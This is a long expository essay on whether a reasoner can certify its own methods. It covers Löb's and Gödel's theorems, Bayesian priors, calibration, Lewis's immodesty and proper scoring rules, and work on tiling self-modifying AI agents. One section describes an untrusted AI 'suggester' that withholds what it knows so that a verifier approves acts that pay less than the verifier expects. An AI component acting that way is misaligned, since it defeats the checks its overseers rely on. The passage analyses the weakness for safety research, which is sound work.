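# Can a probabilistic reasoner vouch for its own prior?

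## Proof, probability and what it means to trust one's own reasoning

In logic and the theory of knowledge, the question of self-trust is what grounds a reasoner can have for relying on its own methods when it must use those methods to look for the grounds. The question takes different forms for deductive proof, in which the conclusions must be true if the assumptions are, and for Bayesian reasoning, which deals in degrees of belief and how evidence ought to change them. Logicians settled much of the deductive case between 1931 and 1955. Researchers working on the probabilistic case have taken much of their vocabulary and many of their hopes from that work.

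### Degrees of belief

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a forecaster wonders whether it will rain tomorrow and has not yet looked at her barometer. She spreads her credence over four possibilities:

| | Rain tomorrow | Dry tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falling | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Barometer steady | 0.10 | 0.50 |

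The entries are never negative and add up to 1, as the rules of probability require. Her credence in rain is 0.40, the sum of the entries where it rains. The whole table is her *prior*, the assignment of credences she starts from.

Now she looks, and the barometer is falling. The standard Bayesian rule for learning is *conditioning*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into simple steps. She sets her credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1. The entries in the falling row add up to 0.40, so she divides each by 0.40 and gets 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for dry. In symbols, her new credence in A after evidence E is P(A and E) / P(E). The calculation uses only numbers already in the table, so a prior fixes in advance what its owner will believe after any evidence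 it covers. Vouching for a prior therefore means vouching for all the beliefs she would learn from it.

*Calibration* is agreement between credence and frequency. If the forecaster announces a 75% chance of rain on a hundred days when the barometer falls, she is calibrated on those days if rain follows on about 75 of them. A colleague whose table has the two top entries swapped, 0.10 for rain and 0.30 for dry, sees the same barometer, conditions just as correctly, and announces 25%. If rain follows 75 times, he is badly wrong because of his prior, even though his arithmetic is correct. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. After a hundred black ravens, some coherent priors raise the credence that the next one will be black and others lower it. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further rule, usually that credence should be spread evenly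 over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise, and they have long argued about that rule.

Calibration also differs from accuracy, which measures how close credences come to the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose the first forecaster's table matches the real long-run frequencies. Someone who ignores the barometer and says 40% every day is then perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 40% of days. But that person is less accurate than the forecaster who reads the barometer, with an average squared distance between credence and truth of 0.24 rather than about 0.16.

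### Proofs, and why people believe them

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could check. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is any formula that has a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms govern 0, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction: if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it.

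A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. *Soundness does not come for free (if at all)* (2023) defines an arithmetic theory as *sound* if all its theorems are true of the actual natural numbers. The argument that PA is sound assumes that its axioms are true and that its rules have *truth preservation*, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The first line of any proof is then true, and each later line is true if the earlier ones are, so every theorem is true. Since "0 = 1" is false, it is not a theorem, and PA is consistent.

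PA cannot carry out this argument itself, even though it includes induction and logicians can turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers by numbering formulas and proofs. The argument uses the word "true", and Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, a logician could use it to build a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, as in the ancient Liar paradox, and derive a contradiction.

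One can add "true" to PA as a new word, with axioms such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are". Heck's *Consistency and the Theory of Truth* explains why these axioms alone are not enough to prove PA consistent. Unless the induction principle also covers statements containing "true", the enlarged theory proves nothing new about numbers. With the wider induction, the theory does prove PA consistent, but it is then stronger than PA, and the same question arises about its own consistency.

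### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency. It follows that a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, suppose the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added to Peano arithmetic (PA). If PA is consistent, it cannot refute that axiom, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, even though one of its axioms is false.

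The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence that the theory is consistent. The real damage was to David Hilbert's hope of proving all of mathematics consistent using only a small, uncontroversial part of it, because if a theory cannot prove its own consistency, no part of it can either.

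Without a truth predicate, a theory T cannot express its own soundness in a single sentence. The nearest substitute is a schema with one instance, □A → A, for each sentence A, where □A means "A is provable in T". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that T proves □A → A only if T already proves A.

The proof needs three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions:

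- *Condition 1.* If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- *Condition 2.* T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- *Condition 3.* T proves □A → □□A.

PA meets all three conditions. The first holds because a proof is a finite object, so arithmetic can verify it by calculation. The second holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as a last line gives a proof of B. The third requires carrying out the reasoning behind the first inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

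The idea resembles Curry's paradox, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains. This is a trick argument that seems to prove anything one likes, say that the moon is made of cheese. Take a sentence S that reads "if S is true, the moon is cheese". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its first half, which makes the moon cheese. That reasoning has just established the conditional, which is S. So S is true, and the moon is cheese after all. Löb's argument puts "provable", which arithmetic can express, where the paradox has "true". Assume that T proves □A → A. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, yields a sentence S for which T proves that S is equivalent to □S → A. Then:

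1. T proves S → (□S → A), by the choice of S.
2. T proves □(S → (□S → A)), by condition 1.
3. T proves □S → (□□S → □A), by using condition 2 twice.
4. T proves □S → □□S, by condition 3.
5. T proves □S → □A, from steps 3 and 4.
6. T proves □S → A, from step 5 and the assumption.
7. T proves S, because step 6 is the very thing S is equivalent to.
8. T proves □S, by condition 1.
9. T proves A, from steps 6 and 8.

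Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is a contradiction. "The contradiction is not provable" is logically equivalent to "if the contradiction is provable, then it holds", so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves the contradiction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a system can prove an instance of soundness, "if S is provable, then S is true", exactly when it already proves S. Suppose a mathematician working strictly within PA wants to establish in advance that an unsettled conjecture is true if a PA proof of it turns up. She can do so only if PA already proves the conjecture. The guarantee is therefore unavailable where it would be useful, such as when a reasoner must decide whether to rely on a successor's proofs before seeing them.

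When a specific derivation t is already in hand, PA does prove "if t is a derivation of F, then F". Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) builds on this. It gives a computable procedure that takes any number n and returns a PA proof that n does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1, and it shows that PA proves the procedure always works. Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends the method to set theory by collecting the finitely many axioms a given derivation uses, then using the theory's proof that this finite fragment is consistent. Artemov concludes that PA's consistency, in Hilbert's sense, is provable in PA. He considers Gödel's sentence too strong a formalization of that consistency, because in unintended models of PA its "for every x" also ranges over infinite pseudo-numbers that encode no real derivation.

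This has force as a correction to the slogan that no theory can establish its own consistency. But PA proves here only that each case is *provable*, and concluding that each case is *true* again requires soundness. PA can even verify a much simpler procedure of the same kind. If n does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1, a calculation proves that it does not; if n does encode one, PA proves everything, including that n does not. Artemov replies to such worries that the case for consistency rests on the ordinary mathematical argument, which would fail for an inconsistent theory, and that formalising this argument only certifies that it uses no outside assumptions. Someone who already believes what PA proves may well be content with that. PA still cannot prove the single general sentence that no n encodes a derivation of 0 = 1, as Grobner also stresses.

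### Trust runs downwards

Stronger theories can prove that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot do. Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof in 1936 by assuming a form of induction along an ordering longer than the whole numbers. If PA is extended with a truth predicate and with induction for statements that use it, the resulting theory proves that every theorem of PA is true. These proofs are unlikely to persuade someone who doubts PA, because they rely on further axioms that a sceptic can also doubt.

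Theories also cannot prove one another consistent in a circle. If one theory proves a second consistent, the second a third, and so on back to the first, then the first can combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from this observation and ask whether a chain can go on forever instead. There is a computable, endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Such chains depend on self-reference and other tricks, and they disappear as one requires more than consistency. Suppose each theory must prove that the next is right about every theorem of the form "there is a number x such that, for all y, ...". Then no computer program can list an endless chain of theories that are themselves sound in this sense. For a still stronger kind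 of soundness, which covers statements about all sets of numbers, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that there is no endless chain at all, so every chain ends in a theory that no later theory supports.

People who use PA still trust it. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) uses a formal account in which accepting a theory of arithmetic commits a person to the instances of its soundness schema, including those the theory does not prove. Gödel argued similarly in a 1951 lecture that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent, and so has a mathematical insight that does not follow from the axioms. One can add that insight as a new axiom, but the larger theory cannot prove its own consistency either.

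### The word "reflection"

Logicians call the schema □A → A a reflection principle, but philosophers of probability use the name for a different kind of principle. *Distorted Reflection*, by Briggs, summarises Bas van Fraassen's version as saying roughly that your current credence in a statement should equal your expected future credence in it. Spohn (2023) states a conditional version: your present credence in A, given that your later credence in A will be x, should be x. The forecaster with the barometer obeys van Fraassen's rule automatically. Before looking, she gives probability 0.40 to ending up with a credence of 0.75 and 0.60 to ending up with a credence of one sixth, so her expected future credence is 0.40, the same as her current credence.

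"Reflection" has other uses too. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* describes reflection in computing as a system's ability to inspect and modify itself. *New report*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "Vingean reflection" to mean reasoning about successors too clever to predict in detail.

To keep the ideas separate, this report calls rules of van Fraassen's kind *deference principles* and □A → A the *soundness schema*. A *reflection schema* is a principle that links the probabilities a function assigns with the probabilities it assigns to claims about those probabilities. It is "outer" when stated about the function from outside, and "inner" when the function itself assigns credence to it.

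### Three ways for a prior to judge itself reasonable

When someone says that a prior judges itself reasonable, they may mean that its owner would not swap it for another. This is *self-recommendation*: according to the prior, no rival can be expected to do better. A similar idea appears in work on agents that can modify themselves. *seeking collaborators*, a project description on the AI-safety site Alignment Forum, says that properties "tile" if agents that have them will avoid changing them when they modify themselves. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to the earlier work on tiling, which concerned agents that act only on proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

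They may instead mean that the owner expects to be accurate or calibrated, which is a different claim. A person who assigns 0.5 to heads on each toss of a fair coin expects to predict single tosses poorly but knows of no better credence to adopt. The forecaster who says 40% every day expects to be calibrated but would rather have the credences of a colleague who reads the barometer.

Or they may mean that the owner can *show* that the prior is reliable, which is *self-certification*. The two forecasters with opposite tables illustrate why expectations are not enough for this. On a hundred days with a falling barometer, one gives rain a credence of 0.75 each day and expects about 75 wet days, while the other gives it 0.25 and expects about 25. Each correctly calculates from a coherent prior that it should expect to be calibrated, but at most one of them is right. Their position is a little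 like that of the inconsistent theory that proves its own consistency, since the favourable conclusion would have followed whether or not it was true.

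## Why the truth-preservation argument fails for probabilities

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an artificial agent that rewrites itself, or builds a successor, could know in advance that the new version will reason well. Most of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, concerns agents that act only on what they can prove. Towards the end they tried to extend the results to agents that act on probabilities, but the argument they had relied on no longer worked.

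The tiling agents draft started from proof because small risks build up over repeated self-rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of surviving a million rewrites is about 37%, and the chance of surviving a billion is effectively zero. In the post introducing the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that proofs add no significant risk per step, provided their axioms are true. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, that risk is still 1% after a billion rewrites.

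### Trust by induction over time

Call the agent that does the trusting the parent and the agent it considers building the child. If both use the same axioms, LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, the parent's trust would consist in a proof that whatever the child concludes will be true. The parent cannot list those conclusions in advance, and if it could, it would hardly need the child. It has to cover them all at once, by induction over time:

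- *Start.* The child begins with its axioms and nothing else, and the axioms are true.
- *Step.* Suppose that everything the child believes at some moment is true. Its next belief comes either from an inference or from a sensor. A valid inference from true beliefs gives a true conclusion, and a sound sensor adds a reading only when the world is as the reading describes. So everything the child believes is still true.

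So all the child's beliefs are true at every later moment. The parent needs to know how the child forms beliefs, but not which beliefs it will form.

A child with twenty on-off sensors could face more than a million combinations of readings, and a parent without the general argument would have to approve the child's behaviour under each one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the parent to check only that the sensors are sound. This required the parent to reason about whether the child's beliefs are true of its surroundings, which they made possible with set theory. Each parent then needed a slightly stronger theory than its child. Löb's theorem also stops an agent from proving the whole argument about a child that uses the same axioms, but an outsider who accepts those axioms can follow the argument and see that it is valid.

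Armstrong noticed that Löb's obstacle does not apply to probabilistic agents but, as Demski and colleagues add, gave no positive result on that basis. Removing the obstacle helps only if there is an argument that it was blocking, and for credences it is hard to say what that argument would be.

### What a credence could have in place of truth

An induction needs a property that the starting beliefs have and that every step preserves. For ordinary beliefs, that property is truth, but a credence of 0.7 in rain does not become true if it rains or false if it stays dry.

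Some logicians have treated probabilities as more general truth values, with 1 for true, 0 for false and the rest in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) names Hans Reichenbach and Hugues Leblanc among them, and Tarski and Ernest Adams among those who objected. In classical logic, the truth values of A and B settle the truth value of "A and B", but the probabilities of A and B don't always settle the probability of "A and B". Before a fair coin is tossed, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5, and their conjunction has probability 0. "Heads" and "not tails" also have probability 0.5 each, but their conjunction has probability 0.5.

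Counting a credence of 0.7 as correct when the event has an objective chance of 0.7 cannot cover every case, as Edgington (1995) explains in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. Many uncertain statements, such as that Goya painted a certain picture, do not concern chance processes. Others concern a process that has already finished, as when a coin has landed but nobody has looked. People are also usually uncertain about the chances themselves. If someone is 60% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 0.7, that 60% is a further credence, and it is no more true or false than the original credence of 0.7.

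Calibration looks more promising, since anyone can compare stated credences with how often the events happen. Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism* calls calibration a "lesser substitute" for truth and illustrates the difference with the sequence 010101... A reasoner who gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1 is perfectly calibrated but has missed an obvious pattern. One who says one third every time is not calibrated. Calibration has some practical value, because the first reasoner could not improve their bets on the digits merely by becoming bolder or more cautious, while the second could.

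Ordinary reasoning can lead from calibrated credences to miscalibrated ones. Suppose it rains both morning and afternoon on half of all days and stays dry on the other half. A forecaster who always gives 50% to rain in the morning and 50% to rain in the afternoon is calibrated on both. If she treats the two as independent, she gives 25% to rain in both, which is coherent with her other credences but only half the actual frequency of 50%. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested a self-calibration condition as a possible replacement for truth, but it would have to apply to the reasoner's credences as a system, because calibration on one set of statements does not ensure calibration on others.

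Accuracy has the advantage of applying to single credences. Kenny Easwaran observes in *Dr. Truthlove* that defending probabilistic credences on purely epistemic grounds, without appeal to bets or decisions, requires assuming either some notion of closeness to truth or that the evidence requires one particular response. But a faultless step can move a credence further from the truth. The forecaster with the barometer begins with a credence of 0.40 in rain, sees the barometer falling and moves to 0.75. If the day turns out dry, the squared distance between her credence and the truth has risen from 0.16 to about 0.56, even though she read the barometer correctly and made no mistake in her arithmetic.

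She can reply that looking at the barometer improves her *expected* accuracy, but the colleague with the swapped table can say the same under his own prior. Both expect an average squared distance of about 0.16. If her table matches the real frequencies, her average will be about 0.16 and his will be about 0.26.

Expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by credence, has the same weakness. On a day with a falling barometer, the colleague has a credence of 0.75 that it will stay dry, so he expects to gain $15 from a $60 ticket that pays $100 on a dry day. He can validly derive the true statement "by his credences, the ticket has an expected gain of $15", but that statement is about his credences. At the real frequencies, he loses an average of $35 per ticket.

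### Small doubts add up

Weakening the induction's claim to "every belief is very likely to be true" may not save it, because a conclusion can be less certain than the premises it follows from. Edgington illustrates this with a student who reads a notice saying that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. The student then meets Bright hurrying away, infers that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub. He is nearly certain of both premises, so he thinks he can be nearly certain of the conclusion. A friend objects that the conclusion fails if *either* premise fails, so it may well be less certain than either premise.

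There is an exact limit on how much less probable the conclusion of a valid argument can be than its premises. If the uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability, the uncertainty of the conclusion is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Edgington shows why with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which stand for two premises with those probabilities. Laid end to end, the matches would measure 1.7, so inside the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap is the probability that both premises are true, so the uncertainty of their conjunction is at most 0.3, which is the sum of their separate uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. Anything that follows from the conjunction is at least as probable as the conjunction, and the same reasoning works for more premises. The student who is 99% sure of each of his two premises must therefore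 be at least 98% sure that Dullard is lecturing.

Two premises add little uncertainty, but with a hundred premises at 99% each, the uncertainties add up to 1 and the guaranteed probability of the conjunction is 0. A lottery with a hundred tickets and exactly one winner reaches this limit. Each ticket has a 99% probability of losing, but the probability that they all lose is 0. Adams and Levine (1975) state the general result in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. If a conclusion depends on every one of its premises, and each premise has uncertainty ε, then about 1/ε premises are enough to reduce the conclusion's guaranteed probability to 0.

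If the hundred premises are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. The same hundred credences are compatible with any probability from 0 to 99%, so a definite answer requires an assumption about how the errors are related. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, one that needs support from experience. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid, the premise probabilities alone guarantee nothing useful about the conclusion's probability, and it looks reasonable only because people tacitly assume that errors are independent.

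A conclusion is safer when it has more premises than it needs. In one of their examples, 629 of 1,000 people tell a telephone interviewer that they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the full set of reports, but it would be rash to believe it. If exactly one report is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the thousand, then each report is 99.9% reliable but the conclusion is certainly false. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, about 6.3 of the 629 reports are then wrong, and the weaker conclusion fails only if 30 or more are. The probability of that is at most 6.3/30, or 21%, however the errors are related, so the conclusion is at least 79% probable.

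Bayesian reasoning is not at fault here, because a Bayesian has a credence in each conjunction as well as in its parts, and so can track how doubts accumulate. An author can reasonably believe each statement in a book and also believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere. But the trust argument needed a standard that the child's beliefs would still meet after any number of steps. Truth is such a standard, but a probability of at least 99% is not, because two beliefs can each meet that threshold while a consequence of both together falls below it.

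In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter proposed using a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value, to bound the total risk even if every step carries some. Another commenter worked out a version in which the expected next value may also be higher. Let X measure how sound the reasoner is, from 0 to 1, where 0 means a failure from which it can never recover. If the expected next value of X is at least its present value at every step, then the expected value of X at any later time is at least its starting value. Since X never exceeds 1, the probability that X is above 0 is at least the expected value of X. A reasoner that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it runs.

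The mathematics is correct, but the commenter who worked it out thought it mostly restated what everyone wanted. Yudkowsky asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from, since a track record in one setting may mean little in another. The commenter who had proposed the idea replied that one could calculate the expectations from a subjective probability distribution "that we have reason to believe is well-calibrated". This reply assumes a reason to trust the distribution, which is what a reasoner trying to vouch for its own prior is looking for.

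### What conditioning leaves in place

Conditioning is the Bayesian counterpart of an inference rule, and it is just as reliable in one respect, because it never makes coherent credences incoherent. But the possibilities consistent with the evidence keep the relative probabilities the prior gave them, even if those were wrong.

The clearest case is a credence of zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence that is well predicted by a hypothesis will raise the hypothesis's credence "unless it is zero to begin with". If the credence in A is zero, it stays at zero after conditioning on any evidence E that has positive probability, because P(A and E) cannot be larger than P(A). The colleague with the swapped table may be in this position without realising it. If he treats every day as a fresh draw from the same table, he has given zero credence to all other tables. After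 a hundred wet days with a falling barometer, he will still announce 25% the next time the barometer falls.

Milder faults in a prior often matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time. One observer starts with even odds between the hypotheses, and another starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the bias towards heads. Each head doubles the odds in favour of that bias, and each tail halves them. Once heads lead tails by twenty, the first observer's odds are about a million to one in favour and the second's are about a thousand to one. Their odds still differ by a factor of 1,000, but both observers are at least 99.9% sure that the coin is biased towards heads.

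They come to agree because both started with the same two hypotheses and read each toss in the same way. *Reflective Bayesianism* describes what happens if the coin is in fact fair. The odds at any moment are 2 raised to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin, that difference keeps returning to zero and eventually passes any given size in both directions. When heads lead by ten, an observer who started with even odds is 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads. Later, when tails lead by ten, she is 99.9% sure that it favours tails. She keeps switching like this forever. Yet her prior gives probability 1 to her settling on the correct hypothesis, because either of the biases she allows for would make the lead grow steadily in one direction.

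She conditions correctly on every toss, so better Bayesian updating would not help her. Demski suggests that she would do better to fix her credences at an even split between the two biases, or to add "the coin is fair" to her list, neither of which is conditioning.

Logic has the same weakness, since valid rules will derive falsehoods from a false axiom. But the trust argument for logic at least has a clear starting requirement, that the axioms be true. The corresponding requirement on a prior is less clear. One candidate is that the prior gives positive credence to a hypothesis that correctly describes the world. Demski writes that, given this assumption, a reasoner can usually expect to make good decisions eventually. The observer of the fair coin, however, would take the assumption for granted and be wrong.

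### When a further fact reverses the verdict

Deductive reasoning is *monotonic*, meaning that if some premises prove a conclusion, adding more premises doesn't change that. Probabilistic support, however, can disappear when more information arrives. A falling barometer reading is evidence of rain, but it may no longer be once we learn that someone dropped the barometer.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an agent with two parts. A suggester, which may be clever and need not be trusted, searches for acts and for proofs that those acts are good. A simple, trustworthy verifier checks each proof, and the agent acts only if the proof is valid. With deductive proofs, the suggester can do no damage by withholding facts, because no additional fact can make a valid proof invalid. At worst, the suggester offers nothing and the agent does nothing.

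Now suppose the verifier approves any act with an expected payoff of at least $20. A fair coin has been tossed, and an act pays $50 if it landed heads and $10 if it landed tails. The verifier hasn't seen the coin, so it calculates 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30 and approves. (The draft gives the expectation as $25, which would also pass, but the stated payoffs make it $30.) But the suggester has seen the coin, and it suggests the act only when the coin landed tails.

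| Coin | Does the suggester propose the act? | Expected payoff, as the verifier calculates it | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | No | – | – |
| Tails | Yes | $30 | $10 |

Over a hundred tosses, the verifier approves the act about fifty times. It expects $1,500 in total but receives $500, even though each of its calculations is correct given what it knows.

The verifier could treat the suggestion itself as evidence, but whether this works depends on how good its prior about the suggester is. The verifier was introduced to avoid relying on assumptions about the suggester. If the verifier knows that the suggester speaks up only on tails, it will condition on that and reject the act, but usually it will have to guess. Suppose it gives a credence of one half to the policy of proposing the act regardless of the coin, and one half to the policy of proposing it only on tails. A suggestion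 then lowers its credence in heads from one half to one third. The expected payoff falls to about $23, so the verifier still approves. It refuses only if its credence in the tails-only policy is more than two thirds.

The same problem affects a parent's trust in its child. In the deductive case, the parent could infer "this act is good" from "the child has proved that this act is good", whatever else it knew. It cannot infer this from "the child has calculated an expected payoff of at least $20", because other information can undermine the inference. If the parent knows or later learns that the coin shows tails, the child's calculation is no longer a reason to approve the act.

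Yudkowsky and Herreshoff patched the problem by letting the agent choose an act only after it has observed every variable that affects the payoff. Their formalism assigns probability 1 to the facts the agent has observed. An agent that has seen tails calculates a payoff of $10 and declines, and one that has seen heads calculates $50 and accepts. The suggester has no relevant fact left to hide, and the parent can trust the child much as before. The old argument carries over directly only at probability 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if every premise of a valid argument has probability 1, so does the conclusion.

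As a result, the agent can hardly use probabilities. It cannot act on a coin it has not seen, however good the odds, or even hold a provisional credence about it. If the formalism gave heads a probability of 0.7 before the observation and 1 afterwards, it would contain both statements about the same quantity, and so imply that 0.7 = 1. Attaching a time to each credence would remove the contradiction, but the parent would still need a reason to prefer the later number to the earlier one.

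In their abstract, the two researchers called the patch "a very crude extension" to probabilistic environments and left open the problem of finding a basic decision criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents. Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that the draft had not even partially solved the problem of tiling such agents. He still considered the work worthwhile because one could now say exactly what goes wrong: an agent that maximises expected utility cannot rely on a separate verifier to keep an untrusted suggester harmless, since probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic.

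## Priors that recommend themselves, from 1971

Even if nothing does for credences what truth does for beliefs, a reasoner could still try to adopt the prior that is likely to be the most accurate. But it needs a prior to estimate accuracy in the first place. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis compared the reasoner to a shopper choosing among consumer magazines that all rank consumer magazines, who has to pick one before using its rankings to decide which to pick.

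An inductive method, in Lewis's sense, fixes a credence in every hypothesis given every body of evidence, so it serves as a prior. One method *recommends* another if, by the first method's estimates, no rival is more accurate than the second. A method is *immodest* if it recommends itself. Lewis knew that immodesty alone is no reason to trust a method. He borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who consulted her crystal ball about whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

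He did think that a method's *lack* of immodesty is a reason to distrust it. Anyone who trusts such a method must also trust its estimate that some other method is more accurate, and so should switch. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust, though not sufficient. It helps in choosing a method only if few of the candidates have it.

### Lewis's search for a single method

Lewis took his candidates from a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described, each defined by a number λ. To predict the next observation, the reasoner adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the k possible kinds, and uses the resulting frequency of each kind as her credence. If s observations include sᵢ of kind i, her credence that the next will be of that kind is (sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ). A larger λ makes her slower to learn from experience. For a coin, λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule,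 (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), so after 7 heads in 8 tosses her credence in heads is 0.8.

Lewis followed Carnap in measuring inaccuracy by the average squared error in estimating, from small samples, how common each kind is in the whole population. Let E be a method's estimate of the sum of the squared frequencies, which is larger for more lopsided populations. Lewis showed that the method recommends the member of the family whose value is

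λ′ = (1 − E) / (E − 1/k).

He then proved that, for any given sample, exactly one member recommends itself. Suppose the 8 tosses, 7 of them heads, are a sample from a very large population. Laplace's rule puts E at about 0.709, so it recommends λ′ ≈ 1.39, a bolder method. Only λ = 1 recommends itself, and it assigns a credence of 7.5/9, or about 0.83, to heads on the next toss. The problem of choosing a prior therefore seems to have a unique answer, at least within this family.

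When the sample is empty or all of one kind, the winner is λ = 0. After seeing a single green emerald, someone who uses that method is certain that the next emerald will be green. Even with no evidence, she is certain that any two things are of the same kind. Lewis considered this plainly unreasonable, but he still required immodesty. He suggested looking beyond Carnap's family or, preferably, changing the measure of accuracy.

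With an empty sample, the absurd answer results from a small difference between a method's λ and the value it recommends. In a population of N things, Lewis's equations imply that the method with value λ recommends λ(N − 1) / (N + λ). If N is 1,000, the method with λ = 2 recommends about 1.994, which recommends something slightly smaller, and so on down towards 0. The difference approaches 0 as N grows.

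Someone who has seen 7 heads in 8 tosses expects a lopsided population. Lewis's measure scores methods on all small samples from that population, including samples that leave out the tosses she has already seen. Bold methods do well on lopsided populations, so her evidence also leads her to recommend a bolder method than her own.

In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), Spielman argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations, and that once it is corrected, all admissible members of Carnap's family are immodest and the criterion has no value. Lewis restated the correction in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) as a rule that an estimate of accuracy should ignore how a method would perform in circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. He presented it as a proposed remedy for the embarrassing case of λ = 0. In 1971 Lewis had considered a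 similar change, counting only samples that include the evidence, but had objected that λ = 0 would still be the only winner when there was no evidence. Spielman's version removes that problem too, but only by making every admissible method immodest.

### Why every coherent prior passes

Priors also recommend themselves well beyond Carnap's family. A scoring rule assigns a score to a credence once the truth is known. The best-known example, the Brier score, can be written as a penalty equal to the squared distance between the credence and the truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains, a scoring rule is *strictly proper* if anyone with a credence p expects p to score better than every other credence.

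A short calculation shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a woman has credence p in a statement and wants to estimate the penalty for a rival credence q. She thinks the statement is true with probability p, in which case the penalty is (1 − q)², and false with probability 1 − p, in which case it is q². Her expected penalty for q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

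The term p(1 − p) is the same for every rival. The term (p − q)² is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so she expects her own credence to have the lowest penalty. The Brier penalty for a set of credences is the sum of the penalties for each one, so a rival set that differs from hers on any statement has a higher expected total. The proof requires only that her credences are coherent, which makes her credence in the statement's negation 1 − p. Conditioning preserves coherence, so after learning something she will recommend her new credences, just as she recommended her old ones.

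The squaring matters. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, someone with a credence of 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for herself and only 0.20 for a rival who is certain, so she would recommend certainty. Ben Levinstein has pointed out that self-recommendation can also fail when the importance of accuracy depends on how things turn out. If squared errors count double when a coin lands heads, someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads expects a credence of 2/3 to do better than her own.

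Jim Joyce defended strict propriety by arguing that every coherent set of credences could be the only rational response to some evidence. If an accuracy measure allowed someone with those credences to expect a rival set to be at least as accurate, she could rationally switch, so her credences would not be the only rational response. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, discuss a version of this argument in which the evidence is the discovery that the objective chances match one's credences. They object that no such discovery could justify some coherent credences. For example, a person can coherently be certain both that a statement has a chance of 1 and that it is false.

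Blackwell and Drucker also point out that Lewis's argument gives no reason to abandon a method merely because another looks equally good. And a person who expects a rival to do better could restore immodesty by changing how she values accuracy, without changing her credences. Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, adds that Lewis's requirement concerns only the credences and values a person has at one time. Extending it to all coherent credences requires a further assumption, such as that a person's values should never by themselves rule out any coherent credences.

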